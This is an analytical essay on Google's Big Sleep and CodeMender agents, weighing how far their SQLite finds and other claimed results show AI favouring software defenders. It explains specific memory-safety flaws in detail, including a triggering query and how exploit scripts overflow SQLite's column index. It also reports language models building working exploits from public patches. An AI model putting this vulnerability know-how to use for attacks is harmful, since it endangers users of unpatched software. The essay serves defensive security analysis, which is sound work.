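# Google's Big Sleep and CodeMender agents as evidence for defensive AI

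## The two agents and how claims about them can be checked

Big Sleep and CodeMender are AI agents that Google built to make software more secure. An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and picks its next action. Big Sleep searches software for security flaws unknown to its maintainers. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, develops it with Google Project Zero, a team of security researchers who look for such flaws in widely used programs. CodeMender, also from DeepMind, began as an agent that repairs flaws, and the version that Google Cloud now offers to customers finds them too. Google points to this work as evidence that AI can favour defenders of software over attackers. Kent Walker, the company's president of global affairs, argued in *A summer of security* (2025) that agents, if deployed securely, can give defenders an edge that no earlier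 tool has.

Both agents are recent. In June 2024, Project Zero researchers Glazunov and Brand (2024) described Project Naptime, which grew into Big Sleep. By early October 2024, Big Sleep had found its first flaw in real-world software, in the database engine SQLite, as Google Project Zero announced soon afterwards. In July 2025, Google announced another SQLite flaw that, by its account, attackers were about to use. On 6 October 2025, *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) presented the second agent, which repairs flaws. Google opened CodeMender to Google Cloud customers on 21 July 2026 (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026, *Now in preview*). On 2 September, it launched the Fairwind Program, which gives vetted defenders early access to its models for security work (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). Two Gemini 4 models, Argon and Carbon, then went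 to defenders first. Zorz (2026) covered Argon on 1 October in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*. Carbon reached defenders in late October and paying customers on 10 November, according to *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026).

### What a vulnerability is and how it gets fixed

Glazunov and Brand reprint a test program with a very simple flaw. The program sets aside two 32-byte blocks of memory. It writes "BBBB" into the second block, then copies text from the user into the first without checking the text's length. If the text is too long for the block, it overwrites the memory beyond it. Text of exactly the right length replaces "BBBB" with "AAAA", and the program then prints a message that it could never print in normal use.

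The missing length check is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use to make software do something its owner did not intend. It is also a memory-safety bug, because it lets the program write outside the memory meant for the text. The crafted text is an exploit, an input that turns the vulnerability into a working attack. Popa and Flynn cite a real overflow of this kind in libwebp, a widely used image-compression library. An attacker used it as part of an exploit against iPhones that needed no click from the victim. Such a flaw is a zero-day, with no patch available, as long as the program's maintainers do not know about it.

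The standard automatic way to find these flaws is fuzzing. A fuzzer runs a program repeatedly on varied inputs and saves the ones that cause a crash. Many fuzzers also track which parts of the code each input reaches, and keep varying the inputs that reach new parts. Testers often add AddressSanitizer, which stops the program as soon as it touches memory out of bounds, because such errors can otherwise have no visible effect. A fuzzer would soon crash the little program above, but fuzzing is harder when inputs must follow a grammar. Most randomly altered database queries are invalid, as Google Project Zero points out, and SQLite rejects them early. Somebody also has to decide which parts of a program the fuzzer can reach, and it can't find flaws in the parts they leave out.

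Whoever finds a flaw, by whatever method, normally tells the maintainers in private. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) includes the usual elements of this practice: notice to the supplier, an embargo on publishing the flaw while the supplier prepares a fix, and an agreed date for publication. The CVE Program is a voluntary international effort that catalogues publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. Each gets a number, such as CVE-2023-4863 for the libwebp flaw. Most numbers are issued by other organisations that the program authorises, including software makers, government response teams and research groups that look for flaws. The organisation whose remit fits best, often the software's maker, gets the first opportunity to assign a number, but a finder can end up numbering its own discovery.

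*CVE-2025-6965* (2025), the CVE Program's entry for the 2025 SQLite flaw, lists Google as the issuer, late June 2025 as the date the flaw became public, and 15 July as the date of the entry. It also includes a CVSS score, which rates the flaw's severity from 0 to 10. An assessor answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, how difficult the attack is, whether the attacker needs an account first, and how much damage could follow. A formula then converts the answers into the score.

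Severity scores are judgements and can differ considerably, so it helps to know who assigned a score and which version of the scale they used. Google gave CVE-2025-6965 a score of 7.2, "high", under version 4.0. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the same 7.2 alongside a 9.8, "critical", under the older version 3. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-6965* gives 7.7, also under version 3, because the Linux distributor judged that the attack is complex and requires some prior access. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), from another distributor, shows the same 7.7 but gives the flaw only medium priority. The US standards agency NIST adds scores to its vulnerability database after publication, using the references in the CVE entry and other public information.

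### From a found bug to an advantage for defenders

A bug reported by an agent is evidence that AI favours defenders only if the bug is real, it matters, and other methods were likely to miss it. Someone must also fix the bug, users must install the fix, and attackers must not gain as much from the same ability.

The easiest of these claims to check is that a bug is real. Language models can write a persuasive account of a flaw that does not exist, but a persuasive account cannot make a program crash. Glazunov and Brand therefore built Naptime with a separate component that checked for the crash whenever the agent reported success. Even a real crash can be unrelated to the flaw the agent was supposed to find. When they tested Naptime on CyberSecEval 2, a set of security puzzles from Meta, they found that many of the puzzles would crash on any input with an unexpected character, regardless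 of the intended flaw. After they removed this shortcut, the best score of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on those puzzles fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

A real bug may matter very little, for instance because no attacker can reach it or because nobody runs the code yet. SQLite's developers fixed the 2024 flaw on the day they received the report, before it had appeared in an official release, so no users were exposed to it. That is the best time to catch a flaw, but it is hard to estimate how much harm the flaw might have caused later.

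Comparing Big Sleep with other methods requires guessing what would have happened without it. Google Project Zero ran a fuzzer for 150 hours of processor time and failed to rediscover the 2024 flaw. In the same post, the team wrote that a fuzzer built specifically for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep. The two statements are compatible, because a general fuzzer's failure is little evidence of how a specialised one, which nobody built, would have performed. By 2026 the alternatives also include other AI models. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), by the Chrome browser's security team, describes a newer bug-finding system that uses both open-weight and proprietary models, so some of what Big Sleep finds might have been found without it.

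Finding bugs faster doesn't help defenders if repairs fall behind. By March 2026, Chrome's security team had already received more bug reports than in all of 2025, and sorting each one used to take a person from five minutes to more than half an hour. CodeMender addresses the repair side of the problem. Flynn, who oversees security and privacy at Google, says defenders gain their advantage by shortening the time between detecting a flaw and patching it.

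Defenders can lose much of their advantage before users install a patch. Chrome's code is open, so attackers can read a fix as soon as developers add it, while most users wait weeks for the version that contains it. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) measured how much a language model speeds up attacks in that interval. They work at Anthropic, a competitor of Google, and gave Anthropic's models 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. The strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, built working exploits for 8 of the 18 without human help, the first in just under an hour. The median time from public fix to released update was 19 days. On Windows, a patch typically takes seven days to reach 90% of the devices in a centrally managed fleet, and the forced restart comes on day 11. The Firefox exploits ran against the engine outside the full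 browser, and an attacker would still need to pick targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But the result means that a published fix helps attackers against everyone who has not yet installed it, so the number of fixes does not show how many users are protected.

Attackers can use AI too, and Google acknowledges the danger. On the page for Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, the company warns that in the wrong hands the same capabilities can become "an equally powerful threat". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*, Google restricted an earlier security model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, to governments and trusted partners for this reason. Google Project Zero argued in 2024 that defenders have an advantage because they can search their code before they release it, when attackers have no users to attack. This seems right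 for new code, but the argument is much weaker for old code. In early 2026 the Chrome team used Gemini to find a flaw that had been in the browser for more than 13 years, and an attacker with a similar model could have found it too.

### What an outsider can check

The most common evidence is a public fix. SQLite and many of the other projects are open source, so anyone can read the change and see that the maintainers accepted it. An accepted fix is decent evidence that something was wrong, but it does not establish that an attacker could have exploited the flaw or how much of the work the agent did. Popa and Flynn reported that open source projects had accepted 72 CodeMender fixes, and that human researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it. The 72 acceptances therefore reflect the work of both the agent and its reviewers, and the announcement does not include the number of patches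 that reviewers or maintainers rejected.

A test input that reproduces the crash is stronger evidence, because an outsider can run it without trusting anybody. For the 2024 SQLite flaw, the input was a single line of database code. In the best version of this check, Xiao and colleagues ran each input on the software before and after the fix, and counted it only if the old version crashed and the new one did not. This ties the crash to the flaw in question and guards against the irrelevant crashes that Glazunov and Brand ran into. However, producing an exploit takes more work than producing a crash, and an outsider cannot tell from the input how many unsuccessful runs came before it.

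A CVE entry can add an outside judgement, depending on who wrote it. If another company credits Big Sleep in an entry about its own product, people with no stake in Google's reputation have looked at the report and decided that the flaw deserved a fix and a number. They know who sent the report, but usually have to take Google's word for how much of the work was done by the agent and how much by Google's staff. CVE-2025-6965 falls short of this standard. Google issued the number and supplied the score, and the entry credits Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". Siemens later added several of its own products to the entry as affected, which is good outside confirmation that the flaw is real and had spread into industrial software, but doesn't show who found it.

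Credits in Chrome's release notes have the same weakness, since Chrome is a Google product and one part of the company is vouching for another. The Chrome team reports that Big Sleep and CodeMender, which scan code changes every day, helped block more than 20 vulnerabilities in May 2026 before they reached users. Chrome's policy is to publicly document every security bug that reaches its stable version, so it does not cover these. Outsiders therefore have the least evidence in the cases where an agent would do the most good. Some claims are even harder to check. Google said that Gemini 4 Argon had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide, but, as Zorz noted, it did not name the product or say whether a patch existed. Google may have good reasons to withhold such details while a flaw is unpatched, but nobody else can assess the claim until it releases them.

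Fixes, test inputs and credits record only successes, so they cannot be used to calculate a success rate. A company may also count far more findings than others can inspect. Another Google tool, from its security subsidiary Mandiant, produced tens of thousands of findings in ten months, of which 12 had CVE numbers when Help Net Security published *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities*. The remaining findings were not necessarily false, because some of the code belonged to private companies and CVE numbers are for publicly disclosed flaws.

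To measure a success rate, someone has to set the tasks and count the failures as well, ideally someone outside Google. The Naptime experiment partly met this standard, since the puzzles came from Meta, but Google ran the test. The scores also depended heavily on the conditions. On one group of puzzles, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 in Meta's original test, 0.71 with Google's tools and a single attempt, and 1.00 with ten attempts. Every puzzle contained a bug, whereas in real software, as Glazunov and Brand stress, much of the work is knowing where to look. No outside measurement of this kind seems to be public for Big Sleep or CodeMender. Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview* says that the company publishes no formal evaluations of the agent by programming language, and that results will vary outside the default languages.

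## The 2024 SQLite bug

Big Sleep found its first bug in SQLite, which many programs use to store data. Google had presented the agent's predecessor, Project Naptime, in June 2024 as a way to measure how useful language models could be to an attacker.

### Project Naptime

Project Zero had been working on Naptime since mid-2023. The team mainly wanted to automate variant analysis, in which a researcher starts from a flaw that developers have already fixed and searches for similar ones. Glazunov and Brand joked that the tool would let them nap while it did their job.

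Their post was partly a reply to Meta's researchers, who had concluded from CyberSecEval 2 that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence. Glazunov and Brand thought the test was unrealistically hard. Each model received a program's full source code and had to answer with only an input that would break the program. The model could not reason in writing, run the program or correct a near miss, all of which a human researcher would do.

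Naptime gave the model four tools. A code browser showed the source of any function or variable and listed the places that referred to it. A script runner let the model write small Python programs, for example to do exact arithmetic or build a complicated input. A debugger let it run the target program on an input, pause at a chosen line and inspect the values in memory. A reporter let it give up or declare success, and declaring success triggered the automatic check for a crash. Each attempt could last up to 16 steps. Glazunov and Brand had hoped that a model would weigh several theories within one attempt, but this worked badly, so they ran many separate attempts.

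The table shows where the improvement came from. It gives the share of available points that Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model that later found the SQLite bug, earned on two groups of puzzles after Glazunov and Brand removed the unintended shortcut from the harder group.

| Puzzles | Set-up | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | Meta's prompt | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
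| Buffer overflow | Naptime | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Advanced memory corruption | Meta's prompt, with AddressSanitizer | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Advanced memory corruption | Naptime | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

The tools greatly improved results on the overflow puzzles, even with a single attempt. On the harder puzzles, the model did slightly worse with the tools than with Meta's bare prompt when it had one attempt, and Naptime scored higher only when the model could try again. Small changes to the instructions also affected scores. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 on the overflow puzzles after 20 attempts, and up to 0.72 once the prompt told it to find a vulnerability and exploit it.

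Glazunov and Brand thought the tools still needed substantial progress before they could meaningfully affect a security researcher's daily work. Big Sleep found the SQLite bug less than four months later.

### The experiment

The team had been measuring Big Sleep's progress on small programs with known vulnerabilities. It chose SQLite for its first extensive test on real software because another group's AI system had found a minor bug there in August 2024, and the team wanted to see whether Big Sleep could find a more serious one.

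The Big Sleep team collected recent commits, which are changes to a project's source code, and removed by hand those that were trivial or only touched documentation. For each remaining commit, they gave the agent the developers' message and the diff, a line-by-line record of the changes. They asked it to search the current version of SQLite for related problems that the developers might not have fixed.

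Google Project Zero gave two reasons for starting from known bugs. Attackers keep exploiting flaws similar to ones that developers have already patched, so fuzzing evidently misses many of them. A known starting point also makes the job easier for a language model, because it replaces an open-ended search with a specific theory that code which had one bug probably has another like it.

The commit that led Big Sleep to the bug was a large change to how SQLite plans certain queries. The agent's summary mentions slow queries and wrong results as the problems the change addressed, although SC Media's *Google’s Big Sleep LLM agent discovers exploitable bug in SQLite* describes the starting point as a previous SQLite vulnerability. The new bug had little to do with the change. The team remarks that this often happens to human researchers too, since understanding one part of a program leads them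 to problems in another. The experiment was therefore closer to a review of recent changes than to a hunt for copies of a known vulnerability. This is arguably better news for defenders, because every project has recent changes to review.

### How the bug works

The flaw was in the code behind generate_series, which produces a run of numbers that a query can treat as a table. generate_series(1,10,1) produces the numbers from 1 to 10 in steps of 1. The table has a visible column, "value", and three hidden ones, "start", "stop" and "step". Each row also has a ROWID, an identifying number that a query can use like a column.

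Before SQLite runs a query on this table, it passes the query's conditions to a function called seriesBestIndex. The function identifies the conditions it can use to avoid producing unnecessary rows. Each condition includes the number of the column it refers to. For the three hidden columns, the function subtracts 1 from that number and records the condition at the resulting position in an array in memory.

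The ROWID is not an ordinary column, so SQLite marks it with the special number −1. Every piece of code that uses column numbers has to handle this case separately, and seriesBestIndex did not. It subtracted 1 as usual:

| Condition on | Column number | Position in the array |
|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 0 |
| stop | 2 | 1 |
| step | 3 | 2 |
| ROWID | −1 | −2 |

The array has no slot numbered −2, but SQLite is written in C, which does not check array positions when a program runs, so the function writes to the memory two slots before the array begins. The array is on the stack, the area of memory that holds a function's working variables, so the team called the bug a stack buffer underflow. In the team's tests, the misplaced write replaced half of the address stored in the variable that points to the condition being examined. On the next pass through its loop, the function follows the damaged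 address to the wrong place in memory.

Google Project Zero described the result as "likely exploitable" but did not publish an exploit. What the write damages depends on the compiler, the program that turns source code into a form a computer can run, and on its settings. Judging from the source code, an attacker also can't freely choose the value written, because the function writes the condition's place in the list of conditions, which is normally a small whole number.

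The agent found a query that made SQLite fail an internal check, but it did not demonstrate the memory corruption. Google had given it a debug build, a version of the program with extra checks for developers. One of these checks, an assertion, stops the program if the position in the array is not between 0 and 2, so SQLite's developers had already written down the correct rule that the query broke. Versions for ordinary users omit the check and continue to the faulty write. The human team's analysis provided the evidence that the bug was more than a failed check.

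### The agent's route to the crash

The agent first read the commit and concluded that SQLite had probably mishandled conditions shared between the branches of an OR. It named two functions in the query planner as the most likely places for a remaining flaw, but neither was seriesBestIndex.

After exploring the code for several steps, the agent tried a modified version of a test that SQLite's developers had included with the commit. The test failed to run because it needed a module missing from Google's build. The agent worked this out from the error message and searched for similar tables that the build included. It found at least four and chose generate_series as a starting point.

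At this stage it had no clear idea of what it was looking for. Its notes mention only "incorrect constraint handling", a constraint being a condition in a query. But queries on generate_series pass through seriesBestIndex, which did handle a constraint incorrectly, and the program crashed. From then on the agent's explanations were much more precise. It identified the check that had failed, worked out which column numbers would break it, and wrote this query:

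```sql
SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;
```

The program stopped at the assertion, and the agent reported the query and the cause. The team considered this summary almost good enough to send to SQLite unchanged. The agent listed "stop" and "step" in the wrong order in its working, but this made no difference because the query relied on the ROWID.

The agent found a real bug by following a theory that was wrong in its details. The team thought its full logs read a little like a human researcher's. This is a reasonable way to find bugs, but it works only when a reliable signal, such as a crash, shows which guesses led to real bugs. For flaws that don't crash a program, such as a missing password check, an agent would need another test of success.

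Familiarity with SQLite may also have helped. In some runs, the model used generate_series without first looking up which tables were available. The researchers wrote that it seemed to know far more about SQLite than they did. Models can learn a lot about a famous open source project from their training data, so they might do worse on a company's private code.

### Why fuzzers had missed it

Years of fuzzing had missed the bug, even though the query that triggers it is very short. Google Project Zero found that nobody had been fuzzing the right code. OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service for continuously fuzzing open source projects, tested a build of SQLite without generate_series. Another fuzzing set-up included the feature, but with an older version of seriesBestIndex that did not have the bug. A third was configured to test the same program the agent received, but hardly anyone seemed to use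 it.

The team then tried to find the bug with AFL, a well-known fuzzer. They followed SQLite's instructions and made sure AFL's starting examples included the words "generate_series" and "rowid". This was the test that ran for 150 hours of processor time without success. Next, they made the job easier, for instance by adding the necessary keywords to the dictionary AFL uses to build queries. They concluded that AFL could find the bug quickly only if it started from an example very close to the crashing query.

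One reason is that code coverage, which AFL uses to decide which inputs to keep, gives almost no guidance here. A harmless condition on "start" and a dangerous one on the ROWID can run through the same lines of seriesBestIndex, differing only in the number that passes through them. A fuzzer that has already tried "start" therefore gets little indication that it is getting closer to the bug. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024), by the OSS-Fuzz team, includes a similar case in another project, cJSON, where a fuzzing program written by a language model found a vulnerability in a function for which people had already written one.

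The AFL result is weaker evidence than it may sound. The 150 hours of fuzzing would take a single processor core less than a week, and the OSS-Fuzz team reported that some projects on its service had received hundreds of thousands of hours. The researchers also admit that AFL is poorly suited to database queries. Their test shows only that the bug was not trivial for a standard fuzzer to find with modest computing time. This fits the Big Sleep team's view that a fuzzer built for the target would probably do at least as well as Big Sleep.

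The missing coverage was also an ordinary human oversight, which somebody could have corrected with little effort by adding generate_series to the OSS-Fuzz build, though that might not have been enough, given how AFL performed. The agent contributed by finding the neglected code without anyone pointing it there. This is useful because people who set up fuzzers can't easily list what they have forgotten.

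Language models can also help with this problem without replacing the fuzzer. The OSS-Fuzz team used them to write fuzz targets, small programs that feed a fuzzer's inputs into a chosen part of a project. The new targets reached additional code in 272 projects and helped find 26 new vulnerabilities. One was in OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet depends on. The flaw had probably been there for two decades, and Google says the existing human-written targets could not have found it.

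### Whether it was the first

Google Project Zero believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown "exploitable memory-safety issue in widely used real-world software". Most of these qualifiers are necessary because other people had used AI to find real bugs earlier in 2024.

The best-known earlier find, which drew Google to SQLite, came from the AI Cyber Challenge. In this contest, run by the US military's research agency, DARPA, automated systems try to find and repair flaws that the organisers have planted in real open source projects. In the August 2024 semifinal, the systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15, according to DARPA (2024). They also found one bug in SQLite that nobody had planted.

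Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, found the bug. It combines language models with more traditional ways of analysing programs. The team's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3* describes the bug. SQLite's text search feature accepts certain settings as a name followed by a value. If a user gave a name without a value, SQLite looked one place past the end of the list, found an empty address there and crashed when it tried to use it, an error called a null-pointer dereference. Atlantis also wrote a patch in about 15 minutes.

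Outsiders can check this find at least as well as they can check Google's. On 6 August, the contest's organisers reported the bug on SQLite's public forum, with two inputs that trigger it (AIxCC Reporting, *Crash in FTS5 Module*, 2024). SQLite's developers wrote their own fix the same day. A week later, SQLite (2024) listed the fix among the changes in version 3.46.1.

The only clear difference between Google's find and Team Atlanta's is that Google called its bug exploitable. Mark Brand of Project Zero explained in IT Brew's *Google’s ‘Big Sleep’ AI agent finds a zero day* (2024) that a null-pointer bug can crash a program, but attackers can't usually use it to take control. The distinction is reasonable, and most security researchers would rather find a misplaced write than a null pointer. Still, Google's claim to be first with an exploitable bug rested on its own judgement that the bug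 was likely exploitable. The two teams showed no public rivalry over credit. Google named Team Atlanta in its announcement, and Georgia Tech quotes Hanqing Zhao, a doctoral student on the team, as thrilled that its work had inspired Google's.

Other finds fall outside the claim for different reasons. The OSS-Fuzz team reported the OpenSSL flaw on 16 September, about three weeks before Big Sleep's bug, but a fuzzer found it, using a fuzz target written by a language model. *Autonomous Discovery of Critical Zero-Days* (Karger, 2024), published by the security company ZeroPath three days before Google's announcement, reports that the company's tool had been finding serious flaws since July, including ways to run an attacker's code and bypass logins. By ZeroPath's account, some were in projects owned by Netflix and Salesforce. Most were errors in program logic, of the kind found in web software.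 Google later clarified that its claim to a first covered only memory-safety bugs, according to ITPro's *Google’s Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability*.

The hardest case to exclude comes from Alfredo Ortega, an independent researcher. In August 2024, he replied to news of DARPA's contest on a public security mailing list (Ortega 2024). He wrote that almost six months earlier he had used a model from the French company Mistral to find a memory overflow in the kernel, or core, of the OpenBSD operating system. This was a memory-safety bug in real software, found well before even Naptime was public. Google could answer that Ortega's "simple tool" was not an agent, that OpenBSD has far fewer users than SQLite, or that his message does not establish whether an attacker could exploit the overflow.

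Google's claim is therefore probably true as worded, but it is narrow and matters little to the case that AI favours defenders. If several groups found real bugs with AI within the same year, including one person who gave away his simple tool, then neither Google nor defenders as a whole could have kept the ability to themselves.

### How exposed users would have been

SQLite's developers fixed the bug on 9 October 2024, the same day it was reported, according to SC Media. The speed is little evidence of how serious they thought the bug was. They say on the project's page about CVEs that they usually fix any bug within hours, and they fixed Team Atlanta's crash just as fast. Anyone can confirm that the bug was real by running the crashing query on a debug build of the old code.

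The bug appears to have no CVE number. Neither Google's announcement nor the list on SQLite's page, last updated in September 2025, gives one. The list does include CVE-2025-6965, the SQLite flaw that Google announced in 2025. Unreleased bugs can get numbers, since the list has one from 2019 for a bug that existed only in development code. But SQLite's developers do not write CVE entries themselves, and they complain that people who want credit for their finds produce too many, often with exaggerated claims. By that standard, Google's restraint looks sensible, though it means that no outside body scored the bug's severity.

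If nobody had noticed the bug, it would probably have reached users in SQLite 3.47.0, released on 21 October, 12 days after the fix. The release notes (SQLite, 2024) list a new ability of generate_series to use conditions on its output. The faulty version of seriesBestIndex contains code for this, so the bug seems to have arrived with that improvement.

Even then, most of them would have been safe. SQLite's *The generate_series Table-Valued Function* explains that the feature is an optional extension that the developers build into SQLite's command-line shell, where people type queries by hand. An application that uses SQLite to store its data would have the faulty code only if its makers had added the extension.

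An attacker would also need a way to run a query of their choice. SQLite's developers say that every vulnerability reported so far has required either this or getting the victim's application to open a malicious database file. They know of only two applications that deliberately run queries from strangers, the browsers Chrome and Safari, and both run those queries in a restricted environment. The developers are also dismissive of bugs in the shell, saying of one from 2021 that somebody with unrestricted access to a shell has "a million easier ways" to cause trouble. They have an interest in playing down flaws in their own work, but Google Project Zero did not name any application in which an attacker could have reached this bug.

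Some press coverage, such as ITPro's headline, made the find sound more dramatic by describing the vulnerability as "in the wild", a phrase security researchers normally use for flaws attackers are already exploiting. Nobody is known to have exploited this one. The ITPro article also reports that the bug would have been difficult to exploit, which seems to be a misreading. The researchers wrote that they did not find it easy to see how to trigger the bug, but they said nothing about how hard an attack would be.

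Google found the bug in widely used software, but in a part that few applications include. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, the security company Trend Micro's programme for vulnerability reports, told IT Brew that the work was impressive but the bug relatively simple. His main reservation was that the agent had SQLite's full source code, which outsiders do not have for a product such as Windows. Lack of source code limits what both independent researchers and attackers can do with such a tool, while the maker of a closed product has all of its own code. Defenders of open source software do not have this advantage. SQLite's development code is public, so an attacker could have run the same search until 9 October.

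### What Google did not report

Google Project Zero did not say how many commits the agent reviewed, how many runs it made or how many failed. The researchers refer to "this successful run", which implies there were other runs. They also did not say whether the agent raised false alarms or whether the experiment found anything else.

These numbers matter because the significance of one success depends on how many runs it took. On the overflow puzzles, Gemini 1.5 Pro did more than twice as well with ten attempts as with one, and a real commit, unlike a puzzle, usually doesn't lead to a bug. If the agent found its bug after 20 runs, a small project could reasonably use it on every change, but if it took 20,000, only a company like Google could afford to, at least at 2024 prices.

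Google also left out how much computing the agent used, though it reported how much processor time AFL had. This undermines the comparison with fuzzing, because readers cannot tell which method had the larger budget, let alone which would find more bugs for the same money. The team did not claim to have settled this, and called its results "highly experimental" and minor next to the leap in bug-finding that followed AFL's release. Brand told IT Brew that many research questions remained open for cases where the vulnerability is "a very small needle in a giant haystack", and that the team wanted to move on to larger programs such as browsers and operating systems.

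## The 2025 SQLite flaw that Google says attackers were about to use

Google's next SQLite announcement claimed that Big Sleep had helped to stop an attack. On 15 July 2025, Walker wrote that the agent had discovered CVE-2025-6965, a critical flaw "known only to threat actors". He said Google had combined the agent with intelligence about attackers to predict that the flaw was "imminently going to be used", and had stopped the attackers beforehand. Google believed it was the first to use an AI agent to "directly foil" an effort to exploit a vulnerability in the wild. Two days later, Joyce (2025), who runs Google's threat intelligence work, added in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that the attackers had "every intention of using" the flaw.

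If Google's account is right, the 2025 flaw is much better evidence for defensive AI than the 2024 bug, which never reached a released version of SQLite. The 2025 flaw was in versions that people were using. But outsiders can't check Google's claim that attackers were about to use it.

### How the flaw works

The flaw is in how SQLite prepares aggregate queries, which calculate a single result, such as a total or a count, from many rows. SQLite lists the columns the query refers to and numbers them from 0. It first stores each number in 32 bits, which can hold values above two billion, and then copies it into a 16-bit field, which can hold at most 32,767.

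When a number is too large for the field, SQLite keeps only its last 16 bits, and the result reads as a negative number. In effect, SQLite subtracts 65,536:

| Position in the list | Value that SQLite stores |
|---|---|
| 32,767 | 32,767 |
| 32,768 | −32,768 |
| 65,534 | −2 |

SQLite later uses the stored value to find the column in its list. If the value is negative, SQLite reads memory before the start of the list. SQLite's developers describe this as an integer overflow that causes a read "off the end of an array", although the read happens before the array's start.

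SQLite doesn't allow that many columns in a single table, but a query can use the same table many times under different names, and SQLite counts each name's columns separately. The full text of Google's technical advisory, which the French academic security team CERT-Renater circulated as *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN589* (2025), includes two scripts that do this. Each creates a table with 2,000 columns, uses it under 33 names and refers to 65,535 columns in all. The last column has position 65,534, so SQLite looks for it two places before the start of the list.

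The effect depends on which part of SQLite uses the bad number. One function turns the misread data into an instruction for the internal engine that runs queries. Another reads from the wrong place and may then write there, which would corrupt memory. Judging from the code in the advisory, the write happens only if the wrong place already contains one particular memory address, so an attacker would have to arrange this first. Google wrote that the flaw can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs their own program on somebody else's machine. The crash reports it published show only a failed check in a debug build and a read of eight bytes outside the list.

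As with the 2024 bug, an attacker needs a way to run SQL, the language of database queries. This usually requires a second flaw, called an SQL injection, that makes an application treat a stranger's text as part of a command. Google's test queries are each more than a million characters long. Many applications would reject queries of that length, but an attacker might find a shorter version.

In the Linux distributor AlmaLinux's copy of the patch, SQLite compares the position with its column limit before storing it. If the position exceeds the limit, the query fails with an error about too many aggregate terms. The limit cannot exceed 32,767, so every position that passes the check fits into 16 bits.

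### How the fix reached users

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | SQLite's developers fix the flaw |
| 28 June | They release version 3.50.2 with the fix |
| 1 July | Google reserves the CVE number |
| 15 July | Google publishes the CVE entry and announces Big Sleep's role |
| 25 August | Google publishes its technical advisory, with the test scripts |

The first two dates come from SQLite. Google's advisory says the flaw was reported to SQLite on 28 June and fixed on 30 June. Time zones could explain why Google's report date is a day after SQLite's fix date, but not why Google dates the fix to 30 June, when version 3.50.2 was already out. Since 30 June was a Monday, Google's staff may have recorded the fix after the weekend. The mismatch doesn't cast doubt on the flaw, but it is unfortunate because speed is supposed to have made the difference in this case.

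Nothing in the release notes for version 3.50.2 (SQLite, 2025) suggests an attack. The fix is one of nine changes, and the developers' stated reason for it, "to avoid downstream assertion faults", sounds like routine maintenance. Such a note avoids alerting other attackers, but it also left users with no reason to update quickly until Google published the CVE entry 17 days later.

Many people get SQLite as part of another product and have to wait for that product's maker to supply the fix. A few hours after the CVE entry appeared, Moroney (2025) opened a ticket, *CVE-2025-6965 sqlite*, to repair the copy in Fedora 42, a version of the Linux operating system. The ticket closed on 1 October, more than three months after SQLite released its fix and five weeks after Google had published scripts that trigger the flaw. Apple's iPhone and Mac software before version 26 was also vulnerable, according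 to CIRCL's *CVE-2025-6965 (GCVE-0-2025-6965)* (2025), which reproduces the entry in the US vulnerability database.

These delays make it less certain that Google cut the attack off. Attackers who already had a working exploit could have kept using it through the summer against anyone whose software still lacked the fix. Google may have warned the intended victims or the maker of their software, and the attackers may have given up once they saw the fix. Google has described neither, so "foiled" could mean anything from blocking an operation to making the flaw much less useful to attackers.

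### What the analysts knew and what Big Sleep added

In The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, a Google spokesperson said that the company's threat analysts had found "artifacts" showing that attackers were preparing a zero-day. An artifact can be almost any trace, such as a file, a piece of code or a server log. The analysts "could not immediately identify the vulnerability", so they passed "limited indicators" to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate it. The spokesperson said these colleagues were at "the zero day initiative", which is the name of Trend Micro's programme. Google presumably meant Project Zero. The Hacker News also printed the statement.

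Joyce writes that without Big Sleep, a person would have had to go through two versions of the source code to find the vulnerability. This suggests that the analysts already knew the target was SQLite, and perhaps which versions interested the attackers. If an attack works on one version but not another, for example, the flaw probably involves something that changed between them. Google hasn't confirmed that this is what happened, but looking for such a change would have suited Big Sleep, which found the 2024 bug by starting from a change to the code.

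With such a lead, an agent has reason to keep looking after its first ideas fail, because a serious flaw is known to exist and somebody thinks it can be exploited. The remaining search was probably still large. Some of the crash reports in Google's advisory list line numbers above 182,000 in a single SQLite source file, and the error, a copy from a larger field to a smaller one, is easy to overlook.

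Google's accounts also differ on who found the flaw. Walker and Joyce present it as Big Sleep's discovery. Google's text in the CVE Program's entry credits Stolyarov, from the intelligence side of the company, with the agent only assisting. The entry was probably written more carefully, because researchers take these credits seriously, and it fits the spokesperson's description of people using Big Sleep as a tool.

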